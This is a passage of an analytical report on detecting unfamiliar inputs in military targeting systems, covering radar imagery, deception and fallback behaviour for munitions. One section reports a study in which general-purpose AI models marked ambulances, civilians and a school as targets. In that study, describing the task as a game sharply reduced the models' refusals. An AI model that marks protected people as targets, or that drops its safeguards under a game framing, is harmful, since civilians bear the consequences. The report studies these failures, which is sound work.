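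Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the training images in both content and style, which fits the good results on far anomalies. They conclude that designers will need different detectors for different settings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly means that one amount of data is enough for every case in the range, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, which helps explain why detectors often work reasonably well in practice. But someone certifying a weapon would need to know which case applies to tell whether the training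 set was large enough.

Li and colleagues raise a different objection to detectors built on ordinary classifiers. They took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear rule to separate familiar examples from unfamiliar ones. The rule learned from examples of both kinds, an advantage that no real detector has, yet it could not fully separate them on the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible rule might have done better, but the result does show that the difficulty lies partly in what the network has learned and not only in the choice of formula.

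A system with other information could tell a dog from a truck, but every way of supplying that information involves some assumption about the anomalies. Liu and colleagues supplied it by retraining their network with a large collection of miscellaneous web images as examples of unfamiliar inputs, which reduced the average FPR95 from 33 to about 3 percent. This works to the extent that the collection resembles the unfamiliar inputs the system later receives, and Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't solve the basic problem.

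*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses language models to propose names for objects that might appear but belong to none of the known classes. Such a list could help a munition recognise an armoured ambulance as unfamiliar, but only if the list included it. Hodge and colleagues warn that slight noise or a minor change of setting can make the accuracy of large pretrained models collapse. They also warn that these models may have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar objects, which would inflate test results.

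### Detecting novelty and detecting error

Unfamiliarity matters to a designer mainly because it suggests that the classifier may be wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should try to detect the mistakes directly. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and propose judging monitors by how well they reject inputs outside it. A classifier can mislabel familiar inputs and correctly label unfamiliar ones.

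A classifier may still handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened the images in a standard test set in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent on the originals to 80, 55 and then 38 percent as the brightness increased. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become out-of-distribution (unlike the training data). At the step where accuracy was 80 percent, a monitor that rejected every image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

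A classifier can also get familiar inputs wrong, which matters more for safety. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the correct answers for which images were familiar. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar, degraded or deliberately altered images. In most tests where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were degraded or altered.

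The 7 percent figure depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test, and that share may be lower on a battlefield. Suppose ten of every 1,000 objects are unfamiliar and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. A perfect OOD detector would flag the ten but miss the 50, so it would catch only about one error in six.

Krumpl and colleagues provide newer evidence that a detector can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. They compared how well three detectors separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar images, and familiar from unfamiliar images. The maximum softmax probability did well at finding errors, with an AUROC of 85 percent. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 50 percent, no better than chance. But GRAM scored about 90 percent at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, whether or not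 the classifier had labelled the familiar ones correctly. For the softmax, that figure dropped from 91 percent to 68 percent when the classifier had mislabelled the familiar images.

A designer could use both and have the munition hold fire if either flags the input. If each passes 95 percent of familiar inputs, the pair passes between 90 and 95 percent, depending on how often they flag the same ones. The munition would catch more errors and anomalies but would also halt more often.

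Guérin and colleagues' proposal is practical because researchers can use it with existing detectors, grading them against the classifier's actual errors. They also found that a detector caught slightly more errors, 77 percent instead of 75, when they fitted it only to the training images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The share of justified rejections stayed about the same.

But grading a monitor on whether it catches the classifier's errors still has the limits that Fang and colleagues describe. Someone has to assemble the test set, and a monitor that catches every error on it may miss errors caused in the field by objects the set left out. Some errors also matter less than others in targeting. Labelling a tank as artillery confuses two kinds of military equipment, but if the classifier labels an ambulance as a tank, the munition may attack a protected vehicle. A test for a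 weapon would have to count the second kind of error separately, because a good overall score could conceal a bad result on it.

### From a detector's score to a system's safety

Hodge and colleagues criticise some authors for treating the familiar as safe and the unfamiliar as unsafe, and for using a detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely the system will operate. They argue that a system can operate safely in unfamiliar conditions, and that one that works 99 percent of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1 percent. They add that most research looks only at the recognition component, not at how a missed anomaly affects the behaviour of the whole machine.

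A detector can also react to differences that have nothing to do with the task. For example, if a robot learns to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings, black ceilings may make its software highly uncertain, although ceiling colour does not affect where the robot can drive. Similarly, a munition's detector might flag an ordinary tank because the field under it is freshly ploughed. Making the detector less sensitive to the background reduces such flags, but according to Hodge and colleagues, a detector that tolerates more noise and changing conditions tends to be worse at noticing small differences between types of object, such as an ambulance and a tank.

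A detector that uses the classifier's own features needs little extra computing, but its performance depends closely on the classifier's, so a gap in what the classifier has learned can make both fail. A separate network gives a more independent check but takes longer to run. Running time matters because a flag has no effect if it arrives after the munition can no longer turn away. Hodge and colleagues note that very few papers report how long their detectors take, and even fewer report the longest time they could take.

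Nearly all the image results above come from photographs of animals, household objects and street scenes. Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the test uses, and that fields other than image analysis lack standard data sets and baselines. A designer therefore can't use these figures to predict how well a detector would perform on radar or infrared seeker data.

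## How detectors perform on military imagery and against deception

Much of the public research on recognising military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. SAR works at night and through cloud. Less research has examined whether software can detect unfamiliar objects in these images. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* finds that the problem has received relatively little attention in remote sensing.

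### Leaving vehicles out of the training set

The standard image collection is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. It covers ten types of ground vehicle, including a self-propelled howitzer, two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. In the usual test, researchers train a network on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then have it classify images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks classify about 99 percent of them correctly.

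Every vehicle type in that test also appears in the training set. To test for unfamiliar objects, researchers leave some types out of training and include them in the test. Radar engineers call such vehicles "confusers". *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) tries to reject them with ensembles of networks.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained on seven of the MSTAR types and held out the other three: the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the BMP-2 fighting vehicle. This made the test demanding, because the known types included the T-62 and the BTR-60, close relatives of the T-72 and the BTR-70. Methods that classified the known vehicles better also tended to do better when unknown vehicles were present. A designer could improve both abilities at once if this pattern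 held generally, but Krumpl and colleagues found no such relation across 56 networks trained on photographs, and the MSTAR result comes from one small collection.

More capable networks may make near anomalies harder to catch. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) tested detectors on image collections that included aircraft types. Detectors that apply a threshold to a single score often accepted unknown objects that resembled known ones, and a stronger encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, could increase the risk. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the network has named. It substantially reduced false acceptances without rejecting more of the known images. A munition using this method would need specific evidence that an armoured ambulance was a tank,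 not just a high score.

### Which ship is missing matters more than which detector

Some studies average their results over several choices of held-out class. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), for example, picked five known and three unknown classes at random from a US defence collection of target images and reported an average AUROC. An experiment on ships shows that an average can hide large differences between classes.

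*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) uses two public sets of satellite radar images, FUSARShip, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, with a resolution of about 20 metres. Both contain cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The researchers trained classifiers on two of these types and held out the third, repeating this for each type with six pretrained networks.

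They compared the softmax score, two distances from the training data, and a "dropout" score, which measures how much the classifier's answers vary over ten runs, each with random parts switched off. The table gives the best network's AUROC in each case, in percent. The distance column gives the better of the two distances.

| Images | Held-out ship | Softmax | Dropout | Distance | Estimated share missed |
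|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 | 88% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 85% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 | 50% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 91% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75.0 | 52.0 | 83.7 | 60% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 91% |

The last column is a calculation from the best AUROC in each row, not a result from the paper. It supposes that the threshold passes 95 percent of known ships and that the scores of known and unknown ships follow bell curves of equal width. Then

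share missed = Φ(1.645 − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The same formula comes within about two percentage points of the measured misses for the near anomalies among everyday photographs, so it is probably a fair guide, but real radar scores may not follow bell curves.

In four of the six cases, the best detector would miss more than eight in ten unfamiliar ships. Even in the best case, tankers in the sharper images, it would miss about half. The softmax and dropout scores for those tankers were at or below the 50 percent expected from chance. To choose the right detector, a designer would need to know which type of ship was missing from the training set, and could then add that type to the set instead. The table also overstates performance, because the best network for each case was chosen after the results were known.

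Sharper images did not always make unfamiliar ships easier to detect. Tankers were easier to detect as unfamiliar at 1.5-metre resolution than at 20-metre, but fishing vessels were easier at 20-metre. Accurate classification did not guarantee good detection either. With cargo ships held out of the FUSARShip dataset, the best classifier labelled the two remaining types with 97 percent accuracy, yet no detector exceeded an AUROC of 63 percent.

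Awais and colleagues also trained networks on one set of images and tested them on the other, with all three ship types included in training. One network trained on OpenSARShip labelled almost every ship in FUSARShip as a cargo ship. It recognised 99.8 percent of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels, but still scored 64 percent overall because most of the ships were cargo ships. An inspector who saw only the overall score would miss this failure.

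### Recognising a vehicle that is not in the picture

A network can also score well on a test by using the ground around the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every MSTAR radar image, leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Radar researchers have known about this shortcut for two decades. Details of how the images were collected might explain it, but they are not public.

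*SAR-GTR* (2025) calls MSTAR too small and its conditions too ideal for judging current algorithms. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a collection ten times larger that Chinese researchers have since built. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. But when Shaya removed the vehicles from these images, a network still scored 63 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

A network that relies on the ground around vehicles to recognise them does worse when the ground changes. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 97 percent to 23 percent. When he trained and tested with only a square around the vehicle visible, accuracy in the new scenes was 31 percent. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but hiding most of it recovered only eight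 of the 74 points lost. The ground left visible may explain some of the remaining loss, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle took up only about 45.

A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs did, and it scored 17 percent in the new scenes.

Shaya tested classifiers, not OOD detectors, but the result matters for any detector that measures distance in a classifier's feature space. If the features describe the ground as well as the vehicle, an unfamiliar vehicle on familiar ground may look normal. A detector could also do well on MSTAR by recognising the field where the images were taken.

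### Gaps in the library

A radar image also changes with the angle at which the radar looks down. Shaya held the number of training images constant and varied their angles. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

Real libraries have gaps for some vehicles but not others, so Shaya also trained a network on 30 types at both a shallow and a steep angle, 45 degrees apart, and on ten types only at the shallow one. It recognised 9 percent of the steep images of those ten types, whereas a network trained without steep images of any type had recognised 22 percent. The first network labelled 89.5 percent of the images as one of the 30 better-covered types, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya suggests it had learned to treat the look of a steep image as evidence for the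 types it was trained on at that angle.

For a munition, the danger depends on which vehicles lack training images from some angles. An army may have images of enemy tanks from every angle but of ambulances from only one. If a munition in a steep dive approached an ambulance from an angle missing from those images, its classifier would tend to label the ambulance as a vehicle with better coverage, possibly a tank. The munition would still recognise real tanks well from that angle, so its operators would have little reason to suspect a problem.

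Shaya describes these errors as confident, but his experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, and did not let the network output "unknown". A separate detector might have caught some of the errors. He proposes a simpler check, in which the system passes a case to an analyst if the library has no images of a candidate type near the recorded angle of view. A munition with no analyst would hold fire instead.

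This check is appealing because it doesn't depend on the image, but it is hard to apply. If the network mistakes the ambulance for a tank and the munition checks only that type, it finds plenty of tank images at that angle and attacks. To catch the error, it would have to check every type that might be present, and if the library lacked images of just one of them at that angle, that could stop every attack from that angle. If a vehicle is not in the library, there is no recorded angle to compare.

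### How a battlefield differs from a test range

Even a different vehicle of the same type can cause errors. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), a network classified 90.5 percent of MSTAR images correctly when it had trained on the individual vehicle shown, and 84.1 percent when it had trained only on others of the same type. A better training method raised both figures but left a gap of about six points. In war, nearly every vehicle a munition encounters will be absent from its training data, and may have damage, extra armour or a load of fuel cans.

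*Known Unknowns* (2021), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out more general reasons why military data go wrong. As Popular Science summarises it, developers train systems on data that are relevant, complete, accurate and of high quality, while conflict environments are "harsh, dynamic and adversarial". Each of those adjectives suggests a different source of unfamiliar inputs:

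- **Harsh** conditions degrade the data. Fog may scatter a headlight's beam across a camera that developers trained in a desert.
- **Dynamic** conditions produce things that the designers did not sample, such as a cluster of hot radiators that an infrared sensor reads as people.
- **Adversarial** conditions mean that an enemy may supply false data.

An error can also start in another machine. Holland Michel gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports few civilians in an area, and soldiers who act on the report with no time to check it. It would be even harder for a munition that received the same report to catch the error. Its own camera and classifier might be working perfectly, and a figure for civilian presence within the usual range would not look like an anomaly.

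Testing helps with the errors it reveals. If a camera confuses trees with people on the test range, its users can watch for that mistake in battle. The report's main concern is failures that never appeared in testing. A self-stopping function would be most useful for these failures, but its designers have the least evidence that it works on them.

### Decoys, camouflage and altered images

The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to jamming and adversarial changes among the requirements for a radar recognition system. Deception can affect a detector in several ways. Camouflage hides the features of a real target. A decoy imitates those features where there is no target. An adversarial pattern misleads the software, often without people noticing anything odd.

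A good decoy is a near anomaly made on purpose. Chen and colleagues' results therefore suggest that threshold detectors would accept many decoys, although the team tested only natural look-alikes. Attacking a decoy in an empty field wastes a munition, but the consequences are much worse if the enemy has placed the decoy beside a clinic or if the altered object is itself civilian.

Camouflage that makes a howitzer look strange, without making it look like anything else, may trigger the detector and cause the munition to hold fire. This is what the gun's crew wanted, so a detector that works as designed can still help the side using deception.

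*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial images can receive high confidence scores even when they belong to no known class. It also describes a method that uses activity near the end of the network to estimate how likely an image is to be unknown. The method rejected many adversarial images, but not all. Success against a fixed set of altered images is also weak evidence that a detector would work against an enemy who has captured a munition and can test new patterns on it.

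Jamming may be easier to detect than imitation. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) uses radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance along the radar's line of sight, and trains one network to identify both the target and the jamming. In the hardest test, where the noise and the jamming were each ten times as strong as the target's signal, the network identified about 76 percent of the targets and 92 percent of the jamming. A munition could treat its target label as unreliable when it detects jamming, without having to determine whether the target is familiar. The result covers kinds of jamming that the network was trained to identify, and an enemy has reason to invent others.

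### Errors that no person would make

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from an adversarial experiment in which a network labelled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. In another, a network labelled turtles as rifles. The turtle error is more worrying in a weapon, because a munition searching for howitzers would ignore an ostrich but might attack a harmless object that it had classified as a weapon.

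Amoroso and colleagues connect these errors to the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might one day make fewer mistakes than competent soldiers. But such weapons could still make disastrous mistakes in situations outside their designers' assumptions, and a person looking at the same scene would avoid many of them. Amoroso and colleagues therefore see human control as a fail-safe.

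This argument does not depend on people being more accurate overall. Suppose a machine would wrongly attack two of 1,000 civilian vehicles and a person would wrongly attack five different ones. If both must agree before a strike, none of the seven is hit. An attacker who leaves the person out because the machine has the better average gives up that protection. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the better average would not by itself justify leaving the person out where a human check is practical.

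People and machines make some of the same errors. An inflatable howitzer can fool both, and in 1994 American pilots shot down two US Army helicopters after looking at them directly. Human review also requires someone to see the image in time, which rules out many of the uses armies want autonomous weapons for.

An OOD detector could take over part of the fail-safe role where nobody is watching, but only if it fails on different inputs from the classifier. Amoroso and colleagues describe a related weakness in software that explains a classifier's decisions. When researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck, the classifier still labelled it correctly, but the software attributed the label to the cloudy sky behind the truck. Given what Shaya found about backgrounds, an engineer who saw that explanation could not easily tell whether it was false or the classifier really was relying on the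 sky.

They also point out that such an attack can suddenly make a predictable system unpredictable. This complicates the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, because a weapon could be predictable enough before launch but not after the enemy alters what its sensors record.

### When general-purpose models could have declined

A different kind of evidence comes from AI models that were free to decline. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov ran the tests in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study by a company that evaluates commercial models. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), they tested 14 models from eight developers. There were three exercises:

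1. **Drone images.** The researchers built a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, medics and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. The models marked targets in frames from attack and observation drones.
2. **Survey flight.** The models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then received an image of the aftermath.
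3. **Satellite images.** The models marked targets in real pictures of Minab, Iran, where a school that US forces struck in February 2026 stands next to a military compound.

The models seldom declined. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that, in the drone exercise, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses to plain requests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79 percent. Many scenes contained real military targets, so these percentages are not error rates. But the models also wrongly marked ambulances, medical staff, surrendering soldiers and, in one scene, 14 civilians.

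The school gives a clearer measure of error. Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 trials, or 69 percent, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. The researchers counted a mark if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 82 percent, and every trial involved the same site.

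OpenAI's three models never marked the school when the request was plain, but they marked it in 28, 41 and 34 percent of trials when told that the task was a game. The building had not changed, so the earlier results do not show that the models had reliably identified it as civilian. Something in how they responded to the plain request had kept them from marking it, and describing the task as a game weakened that effect.

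In the survey flight, GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although an image of casualties followed 20 of its reports. Some models did stop. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a run in which Opus 5.5 refused to continue, but only after its answers had led to simulated strikes on four adults and two small children. In one test sequence, its refusal rate fell from about 90 percent to about 20 percent when the researchers made the same scenes look like game graphics. The change of style made the model less cautious, whereas a designer would want an unusual-looking image to make a weapon more cautious.

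Giving a system the option to stop does not ensure that it will. The trigger for suspension should not depend on how someone describes the mission, and a designer cannot assume that it will still work after a software update. NDTV reports that Opus 4.5 marked a target in 6 percent of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, did so in 92 percent.

An OOD detector would probably not have prevented the worst of these errors, because ambulances and schools are familiar objects that a general-purpose model can usually name. The models failed to treat them as legally protected, rather than failing to recognise them.

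The study's results apply much less to purpose-built targeting software. Such software compares objects with a fixed set of profiles and may not take instructions in words, in which case a story about a game could not influence it. It may also recognise fewer kinds of object, since a classifier trained only on tanks and howitzers has no class for an ambulance. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law or performance in a deployed weapon, and did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations should cover the whole system, including its data, its operators and the speed at which they work. Neither the Vals study nor the radar experiments evaluated a whole weapon system.

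General-purpose models could still affect dedicated software through its training data. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers thought such models were too slow, and drones' onboard computers too limited, for easy use in real-time targeting. They saw a more immediate risk in using the models to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could then use to train targeting software. If a model labelled ambulances as targets in that video, the software would learn to recognise them as targets, and a detector built from the same data would treat them as familiar.

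## Whether stopping is safe, and what it costs

An OOD flag has no effect unless another part of the weapon acts on it. A munition in flight cannot just switch off, because it would fall on whatever was underneath. Aviation engineers have a standard way to take control from software they do not fully trust, called runtime assurance.

### A monitor, a switch and a simpler controller

Runtime assurance lets an unverified component run a machine for as long as a simpler, verified one is ready to take over. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces to a 2001 publication by Sha. It has four steps:

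1. The learned component proposes an action, such as steering left.
2. A monitor compares the component's inputs and outputs, or the machine's position and speed, with limits that engineers set in advance.
3. If the machine is about to cross a limit, a switch disconnects the learned component and connects a backup controller.
4. The backup controller takes the machine to a fallback state, such as standing still on a taxiway.

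The backup can be simple. Auto GCAS, which stops US fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a preset roll and pull-up, according to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the Boeing 777 pairs a complex flight controller with a second one based on the older 747's control laws.

The switch must act while the backup can still work. For a taxiing aircraft, the limit is therefore the last point from which braking will keep it on the runway. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) grades its monitor on this basis, counting a warning only if it comes a set time before the failure.

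*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that the monitor, switch and backup also have to be more trustworthy than the component they oversee. This is a problem for a weapon, because an OOD detector is often a learned function too, and one that uses the classifier's own features can fail along with it. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler than the learned component. They can for a taxiing aircraft, because satellite navigation can measure how far it has strayed from the centreline without any image recognition, but no comparable instrument can determine whether an object is a howitzer.

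A simple monitor can still compare a munition's position with a map of the permitted area, or calculate an object's length from its range and its size in the image and reject anything too short to be a howitzer. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) use a similar check for aircraft in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. A network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image, and the system rejects the result if the corners do not fit the runway's known shape. They added this check because a network's own estimate of its uncertainty can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

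A length check would reject a garden shed but accept a combine harvester of the right length. Runtime assurance is therefore much better at enforcing limits on where and when a weapon may attack than at confirming what the target is.

### Tests on taxiing and landing aircraft

In Cofer's demonstration, a network steered an aircraft along a runway using a camera. The team deliberately trained it badly, on morning images only, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and could slow or halt the aircraft to keep it on the runway. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some needless stops.

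*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) gives figures for a similar task, in which a network steered a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres a second in a flight simulator. The researchers worked out which positions and lighting conditions would eventually lead the network to steer the aircraft off the runway. They used the results to train a second network to recognise dangerous images and trigger a fallback controller. They trained it on 240,000 images from three runways in the morning and at night, then tested it on those runways and two new ones in the evening.

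At an ordinary threshold, this failure detector caught 98.0 percent of the dangerous images on average and judged 94.3 percent of all images correctly. A stricter threshold raised the share of dangerous images caught to 99.2 percent, cutting misses by more than half, but lowered overall accuracy to 89.8 percent. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, the detector caught 99.9 percent of dangerous images but judged only 70 to 72 percent of all images correctly, and almost all of its errors were false alarms.

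The stricter threshold came with a statistical guarantee of 99.5 percent, but the guarantee covers only images like those used to set the threshold. Those images included none taken in the evening and none of the new runways.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the size of an error in reading an image was a poor predictor of accidents. The steering compensated for some large errors, while some small ones sent the aircraft off the runway. Disagreement among five networks was also a poor warning sign, because in some positions all five were wrong with high confidence.

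False alarms were even more common in a test of aircraft landing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran a runway-finding network on 2,212 synthetic images, and it made errors on 20.2 percent of them. They added three monitors: one compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended approach, another checked the image for unusual brightness, colour and detail, and the third examined activity inside the network. Together, the monitors reduced the share of images with uncaught errors to 10.5 percent, but they also needlessly rejected 31.1 percent of all images, which made up about 76 percent of their rejections.

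In heavy simulated fog, the image monitor had to reject about 95 percent of the images to catch nearly every error, even though the network handled 71 percent of the images correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available enough of the time for safety-critical use.

A taxiing aircraft can brake, but if it stops on a runway it gets in the way of others, and Cofer lists avoiding needless stops as a requirement. Many weapons have no fallback as harmless as standing still.

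### The time budget

Designers often make a monitor wait for several bad frames in a row, so that a single bad frame does not trigger a halt. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a taxiing aircraft that aborts after ten consecutive failed checks. About 18 percent of the paper's test images failed the check. An odd scene usually stays odd from one frame to the next, so ten consecutive failures are more likely than if frames failed independently, when the chance for any given ten frames would be about three in 100 million.

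At 30 frames a second, ten frames take a third of a second. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second covers less than two metres in that time, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 100 metres. More generally, a halt can work only if

distance to the target > speed × (monitoring time + switching time + time for the fallback manoeuvre)

The manoeuvre usually takes the most time. Suppose the missile must miss the target by at least 50 metres and can accelerate sideways at five times the force of gravity, about 49 metres per second squared. The sideways distance is ½at², so the turn takes √(2 × 50/49), or about 1.4 seconds, during which the missile flies another 430 metres. Including the 100 metres it flies during monitoring, it must receive the first of the ten frames at least 530 metres from the target, even if switching takes no time.

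The clearest images may therefore come too late. If the camera has 64 pixels per degree, a vehicle seven metres long spans about 48 pixels at 530 metres and about 257 at 100 metres. The missile's software might easily recognise an ambulance at 100 metres, but by then the missile can no longer avoid it.

### Where each weapon can go

**A loitering munition** has the most options. It can keep circling, fly to an empty area, destroy or neutralise itself, or return and land if the design allows. Circling endangers almost nobody and allows the attack to resume. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly distinguishes between a recovery that ends an aircraft's flight and one that hands control back to the main controller. But circling only postpones the decision until the fuel runs out, so the munition also needs a fallback state that ends the flight.

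Each of these options endangers someone. Self-destruction scatters fragments over anyone below. A neutralised munition leaves explosives in a field, where a farmer could find them. A munition that returns with a live warhead puts its launch crew at risk.

Choosing a landing place in advance lets an aircraft divert as soon as a monitor raises the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a drone whose software looks for safe roofs during normal flight, avoiding hot surfaces and building work. A munition with a warhead would need open ground instead. If it used its camera to check that the ground was empty, it would be relying on the same perception software that had just proved unreliable. People could instead mark empty sites on a map before launch. This method is cruder, and the list may be out of date by the time the munition needs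 it, but a simple controller can use it.

**A missile in its last seconds** can turn aside, blow itself up or disarm its warhead. Turning aside moves the danger from people near the target to people where the missile comes down, who may have no connection with the attack. Blowing up early still throws fragments forward at high speed. Disarming is quick and probably does the least harm, but a 100-kilogram missile travelling at 300 metres a second still hits with about the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Designers might reasonably allow turning only outside the 530 metres and disarming only inside it.

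**A ship's defensive gun** can stop firing almost at once, although it cannot recall shells in the air. It can then keep tracking the object while the crew decides what to do or uses another defence, such as decoys. Holding fire mainly endangers the crew. If the gun can begin hitting a missile at 1,500 metres and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the ship has five seconds to stop it. A ten-frame monitor takes a third of a second. If an officer then needs four seconds to understand the alarm and decide, the gun has less than a second left to fire.

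When failing to fire at a missile is a worse error than firing at the wrong target, the threshold for firing is low, as discussed earlier, so halting may be the wrong response to an unfamiliar object. The gun could instead fall back on a simple radar-based rule, such as continuing to fire at anything low and fast on a collision course and holding fire at everything else. This rule would still put low-flying friendly aircraft at risk, so it would also need to include a check for friendly identification signals.

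**A swarm** has all the fallback states of its members, but they have to be coordinated. If one munition breaks off its attack on a harvester, another may attack it a moment later. The halt therefore has to apply to the object, and the munitions have to share its location. The swarm also needs a rule for how much weight to give a single flag. If each of 50 munitions wrongly flags a familiar vehicle as unfamiliar 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. A swarm that stopped at any one flag would therefore rarely attack. If stopping required a majority, the attack might go ahead even when the only munition close enough to detect the red cross on an ambulance had flagged it.

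Their errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because all 50 run the same software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, warns that many weapons of one type could share a fault and fail at the same time. According to *GURU*, the nuclear industry's main concern about simultaneous failures is a fault present in every identical copy of a program, and the established defence is to vary the design. A swarm with two or three different detectors would cost more to build and test but would be less likely to halt, or to miss an ambulance, all at once. Simultaneous halts are also dangerous because 50 munitions may converge on the same empty field or leave 50 unexploded warheads in it.

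### Forty-nine needless halts

Consider a munition that examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

- Unfamiliar objects caught: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Unfamiliar objects missed: 1
- Familiar objects wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49

The munition halts 68 times. If it would have handled the familiar objects correctly, 49 of those halts, or 72 percent, are needless. The detector classifies 95 percent of each group correctly, but the familiar group is 49 times larger. For even half of the halts to be justified, engineers would have to cut the share of familiar objects wrongly flagged to just under 2 percent, while still flagging as many unfamiliar ones.

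A 95 percent catch rate is also optimistic. The recent detector described earlier missed about 61 percent of near anomalies in its worst result. At that rate, the munition would miss 12 of the 20 and still stop needlessly 49 times.

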